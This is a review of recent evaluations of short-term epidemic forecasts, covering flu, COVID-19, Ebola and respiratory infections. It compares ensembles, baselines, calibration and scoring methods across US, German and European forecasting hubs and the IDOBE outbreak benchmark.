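The most recent large evaluation is CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). Between November 22, 2025 and May 20, 2026, 34 teams used 53 models to forecast weekly flu admissions for the country, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. CDC scored the 39 models that submitted at least 75% of the forecasts.

CDC's ensemble ranked seventh of the 39 models by relative WIS, based on the season overall rather than one-week forecasts alone. It was one of 12 models that beat the no-change baseline in every jurisdiction. The other 27 were not necessarily bad, since a model could lose to the baseline in one small state and do much better elsewhere.

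National admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed the increases in late December and the decreases in mid-January, so the forecasts were first too low and then too high. CDC illustrates this with national forecasts from six dates, too few to give a coverage rate. In February, CDC had already warned on its weekly forecast page that accuracy was falling during rapid changes in admissions.

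*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler 2026) gives a longer record for one FluSight model, Influpaint. The model treats a flu season as an image, with weeks on one axis and places on the other, and fills in the missing weeks using a method also used to generate pictures. Its real-time forecasts improved substantially between 2022 and 2025. In the 2024–25 season they were highly accurate but somewhat overconfident.

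### Respiratory infections in Germany and Europe

Schienle evaluates real-time forecasts of visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections, and of hospitalizations for severe ones, in Germany in 2024–25. Teams ran eight models for these two indicators. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks.

One of the models' two main problems was in the nowcasts. These were generally reliable, but after the Christmas break some models' estimates for early January were too high.

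This can happen when a model corrects for late reports using data from the holidays, when reporting is slow. Suppose the authorities normally receive reports of 80% of a week's hospitalizations by the forecast date, but only 60% over Christmas. If the model still uses 60% in early January, after reporting has recovered, it will turn 800 reports into 800 ÷ 0.6 = 1,333 hospitalizations, when the correct estimate is 800 ÷ 0.8 = 1,000. A forecast that starts from the higher number will probably be too high, even if its growth rate is right.

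The second problem was that many models predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early. They predicted that severe infections would peak in late January, but the peak came in mid-February. Forecasts that turn down while hospitalizations are still rising are too low, so the season's forecasts erred in both directions within about a month.

*Integrating Nowcasts into an Ensemble of Data-Driven Forecasting Models for SARI Hospitalizations* describes a retrospective test on the same kind of severe infections during the previous winter, 2023–24. The ensemble combined a time series model, a neural network and a method based on decision trees. Its forecasts were well calibrated up to four weeks ahead but performed less well during an unusual double peak.

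*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (Gozzi, Gioannini and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results from a larger European evaluation. It covers RespiCast, the forecasting hub that ECDC launched in 2023. In the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, teams forecast flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries, one to four weeks ahead. The ensemble beat a no-change baseline on both WIS and absolute error in most countries and forecasting rounds. Its prediction intervals were reliable overall but tended to be too narrow, especially in some countries.

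The ensemble lost some of its advantage in certain weeks. Gozzi and colleagues think the likely causes were lower participation by teams, the course of the epidemic, noisier data and reporting delays. These causes are hard to separate because a holiday can cause several of them at once.

*Chronos-2* (2026) presents a single general-purpose model that has since beaten the RespiCast ensemble at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. The model is a neural network that its developers trained on other time series and applied to the European data without further training. The result doesn't show that the model is better one week ahead. If the comparison used revised counts, that would also have given the model an advantage.

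### A benchmark of 10,799 outbreaks

Live evaluations cover few epidemics, so researchers also test methods on data from past ones. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *IDOBE*, collected 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, from smallpox in 1910 to flu, COVID-19 and RSV in 2025. They cut long surveillance series into single waves and used 11 methods to forecast waves as they unfolded, one to four weeks ahead.

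Two of the methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS), are standard statistical techniques. ETS gives the most weight to recent weeks and can extend a trend. Both methods were fitted only to earlier weeks of the wave being forecast. The other nine were neural networks, which were trained on 60% of the outbreaks and then used to forecast others. The table shows one-week results for five of the methods; lower is better in every column.

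| Method | Average percentage error of the median | Normalized squared error | Normalized WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 56.1% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| ARIMA | 67.1% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| MLP (simple neural network) | 65.3% | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| N-BEATS (neural network) | 51.5% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| TFT (transformer neural network) | 49.5% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

ETS had the lowest squared error, but its WIS was about 50% higher than TFT's. Their medians were of similar quality, so the higher WIS probably came from ETS's intervals. ETS calculates these by assuming that errors follow a bell curve, often with only a few weeks of data.

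The ranking was different at four weeks, when MLP was the best method on all three measures. Its normalized WIS had barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.5, while that of ETS had risen from 4.1 to 7.4.

Across horizons, ETS did best before the peak and TFT did best after it. ETS may have done well before the peak because it extends the recent rise, which is often accurate at that stage. TFT was trained on thousands of complete outbreaks, including their declines, which should help more after the peak. But a forecaster can't switch methods at the peak, because nobody knows the peak date until later.

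Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to the training and test groups at random. A network could therefore train on a flu wave in one state and be tested on the same wave in a neighboring state. This would favor the neural networks, so ETS's lead before the peak is more convincing than the networks' lead after it. The 11 methods also don't include a forecast of no change, so the benchmark can rank them but can't show how many were worth using.

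### Ebola in 2014–15 and COVID-19 in 2020–21

The Ebola forecasts for the Western Area of Sierra Leone are among the few older forecasts with separate one-week results. Funk and colleagues began publishing weekly forecasts in November 2014. They later tested 16 versions of their transmission model on the weeks from late August onward, making 24 one-week forecasts with each version.

They tested calibration by looking at where each count fell in its whole forecast distribution. From these positions they calculated a p-value, the probability that calibrated forecasts would give at least as uneven a pattern by chance. They treated a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration, and 0.01 or less as good evidence of it. They did not publish coverage at the 50%, 80% or 95% level.

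| Horizon | p-value, best version | p-value, published version | Average error, best version | Average error, no-change model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.26 | 0.02 | 42 cases | 47 cases |
| 2 weeks | 0.14 | 0.02 | 65 cases | 61 cases |
| 3 weeks | 0.03 | below 0.01 | 93 cases | 71 cases |

The best version's average error was 11% lower than the no-change model's at one week, but 7% higher at two weeks and 31% higher at three. A simple time series model had an average one-week error of 43 cases, so modeling transmission barely improved the median's accuracy. The transmission model's main advantage was better calibration.

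The good calibration result is only limited evidence, because 24 forecasts are too few to detect moderate miscalibration and only 4 of the 16 versions passed the test at one week. The version that the team published during the epidemic did not pass. Funk and colleagues say they would have noticed this if they had tracked their results at the time, because the ranking of the versions changed little from very early on.

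The record of US COVID-19 case forecasts is far larger and less favorable. Lopez and colleagues scored about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021, for one to four weeks ahead. About 9.4 million of these were for counties. The period contained only a few national waves, so the number of independent tests was far smaller.

Seven of 22 models beat the no-change baseline on relative weighted interval score (WIS) at the state level, and 11 did at the national level. Most models' prediction intervals were too narrow. Only one model had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale, and coverage for some models was as low as 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any scale. For most models, the 80% intervals also contained well under 80% of outcomes.

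One-week forecasts did better than four-week ones, but they failed at important times. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the hub ensemble's one-week 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the state and territory counts. CDC posted its last forecasts in December 2021, when the Omicron variant was just starting to spread, and the counts for most places fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon.

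### Do failures cluster at turning points?

Forecasts tend to do worst in the weeks of rapid change on either side of a peak. For US COVID-19 cases, Lopez and colleagues found that most teams scored worst during growth, next worst during decline, and better at peaks and low points. Teams generally predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline. The FluSight ensemble's failures in late December and mid-January fit the same pattern.

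As in the eight-week example, forecasts of no change are too low during growth, and forecasts that extend the trend are too high at the peak. Both methods have difficulty when growth is fast and its rate is changing. A no-change baseline does well at a peak, so a model can be reasonably accurate there and still do worse than the baseline.

Forecasts can miss a peak in either direction. In the US COVID-19 record, forecasts of a further increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. The German models of 2024–25 predicted the downturn too early. A model trained on past winters may predict that a wave will end at about the usual time, but forecasters in 2020 had no earlier COVID-19 seasons to learn from.

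The holidays may cause some of the failures around winter peaks. The US flu peak of 2025–26 fell in the week of Christmas, and the German nowcasts went wrong just after the holiday. People may put off seeing a doctor during the holidays, and offices may report late.

### Do ensembles still beat single models?

Ensembles usually beat the average model, but not always the best one. RespiCast is the clearest recent success, since its ensemble outperformed the individual models in most countries and rounds. Hines and colleagues found that the FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts in each of the ten seasons they studied, up to 2024–25. No single type of model was consistently the best.

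However, six models ranked above the FluSight ensemble in 2025–26. Schienle reports that the German ensemble of 2024–25 was among the best forecasts but did not consistently outperform individual models, although ensembles had done so in earlier related projects.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* had already found some mixed results. Thirteen teams made real-time forecasts for ten weeks in autumn 2020, and the researchers fixed their evaluation plan in advance. They concentrated on one- and two-week forecasts because changes in restrictions affect these less than longer-range ones. The ensembles did well, particularly on coverage, but were not clearly better than the single models.

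The benefit of combining models can vary greatly within one country and season. In the winter of 2024–25, the UK Health Security Agency forecast hospital admissions in England for the next 14 days. According to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the agency's flu ensemble scored 58% better on average than the individual models, but its COVID-19 ensemble scored only 2% better. These scores average all 14 days, so they are not one-week results.

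The evidence for ensembles is weaker for one-week forecasts alone. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) produced 133 weekly forecasts of virus levels with 11 models, each using only the latest ten weeks of data. ARIMA and a method that fits a smooth curve did best at one and two weeks in most regions. Ensembles did best at three and four weeks, especially nationally and in the Midwest and West.

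*Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* reports a similar pattern for mpox in Germany in 2022–23. A single model had the lowest squared error one and two weeks ahead, and an ensemble had the lowest three and four weeks ahead. The ensemble also had the best coverage most often, and its 95% intervals contained 89.7% of outcomes on average.

These two studies don't settle the question for forecast hubs, because the studies' ensembles combined versions of the same modeling approach, whose errors are probably more alike than those of independent teams. But ensembles would plausibly help less at one week, when most models start from the same recent count and have had little time to diverge.

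As with the small ensembles in the European COVID-19 hub, the best single model is easier to identify after a season than before it. A team's experience may help predict its accuracy. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast more accurately, though the association was statistically significant in only four seasons. Past performance may also help, but the US COVID-19 hub's ensemble that weighted models by past performance did not beat its simple median.

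LNQ-ens1, the model that beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, itself combined three machine learning models. Its team chose the weights by hand each week, based on the previous week's results. It submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether LNQ-ens1 succeeded because of the hand weighting, one of the three models or the data it used.

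### Are seasonal diseases easier to forecast than new outbreaks?

A long record of past epidemics should help forecasters, because it shows when waves usually peak and how high they get. Flu and a new disease can be compared most closely by counting the models that matched or beat a no-change baseline in every location. In FluSight's 2025–26 season, 12 of 39 models beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. For COVID-19 cases in 2020–21, only two of the 22 state-level models matched or beat it in all the states and territories included.

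This suggests that flu is easier to forecast, but the two records differ in other ways. The flu teams predicted hospital admissions, while the COVID-19 teams predicted reported cases, which depend more on how many people get tested. The flu season also came about five years later, and many forecasters had gained experience by then.

In the IDOBE benchmark, a long record was not enough for good forecasts when the counts were erratic. All of the methods did relatively well on flu-like illness and flu admissions but poorly on polio and smallpox, which also had long records. Polio supplied 2,442 outbreaks over 50 years, more than any other disease in the collection, so the neural networks had more polio waves to learn from than flu waves.

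A long record doesn't help much when a season is unusual, as the German double peak of 2023–24 showed. Some one-week forecasts of new diseases, however, have been good. The European COVID-19 hub's median ensemble comfortably beat its baseline, and the best version of the Sierra Leone Ebola model narrowly beat a forecast of no change.

The accuracy of one-week forecasts therefore seems to depend at least as much on how quickly the epidemic is changing as on whether the disease is new. Recent counts contain much of the information needed for a one-week forecast, whatever the disease. Data from past seasons should help more at three or four weeks, when the forecaster has to judge whether a peak is coming.

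### How the target, the data and the score affect the results

Some quantities are easier to forecast because another data series changes before they do. Lopez and colleagues report that most US teams beat the baseline when forecasting COVID-19 deaths, while fewer than a third did so for state-level cases. Reported cases rise before deaths, but no standard surveillance series reliably rises before cases.

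Most COVID-19 models did better relative to the baseline in places with large populations than in places with small ones, probably because chance has a greater effect on small counts. A county official can therefore learn little about the accuracy of a local forecast from a result for a whole country.

**Data quality.** The German teams had to estimate recent counts before they could forecast. Retrospective tests often avoid this difficulty. For example, Alhassan and colleagues took their whole wastewater series from a single October 2024 data release, so their models may have had cleaner recent data than a live forecaster would. This advantage probably matters most at one week ahead, where an error in the starting count can make up much of the total error.

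But data revisions don't explain every failure. When Lopez and colleagues left out the weeks whose counts had later changed, their main findings stayed essentially the same. In England the revisions averaged only 1.3% for COVID-19 and 4% for flu, yet the COVID-19 ensemble was barely better than the individual models.

Adiga and colleagues divide each weighted interval score (WIS) by the observed count. A WIS of 10 becomes 2 if 5 cases occurred and 0.02 if 500 did, so weeks with few cases can dominate the average. Ordinary WIS gives the most weight to weeks with large counts. The poor results for polio and smallpox may partly reflect weeks with very few cases. Dividing by the observed count also favors low forecasts, as percentage errors do.

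Another reason the IDOBE scores are not comparable with those from other studies is that they are unusually large relative to the forecast errors. A WIS is normally smaller than the median's absolute error, but the best normalized WIS at one week was 2.7, more than five times the corresponding percentage error. The published formula appears to penalize misses more heavily than the standard one, although this could be a misprint.

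The same forecast can do better than its alternatives on one score and worse on another. The researchers in England compared their flu ensemble with retrospective combinations of three models. Nationally, the ensemble was 47% better at predicting the number of admissions, but on average it was 22% worse at predicting whether admissions would increase, decrease or stay stable.

In the mpox forecasts for Germany, the best model's average absolute error was about 11 cases, but its one-week mean squared error was 559.9, which corresponds to a typical error of about 24 cases. The second figure is much higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight, so a few bad weeks can raise it considerably. The model's WIS was 55% to 71% better than ARIMA's across the four horizons, whereas FluSight uses a no-change baseline for comparison.
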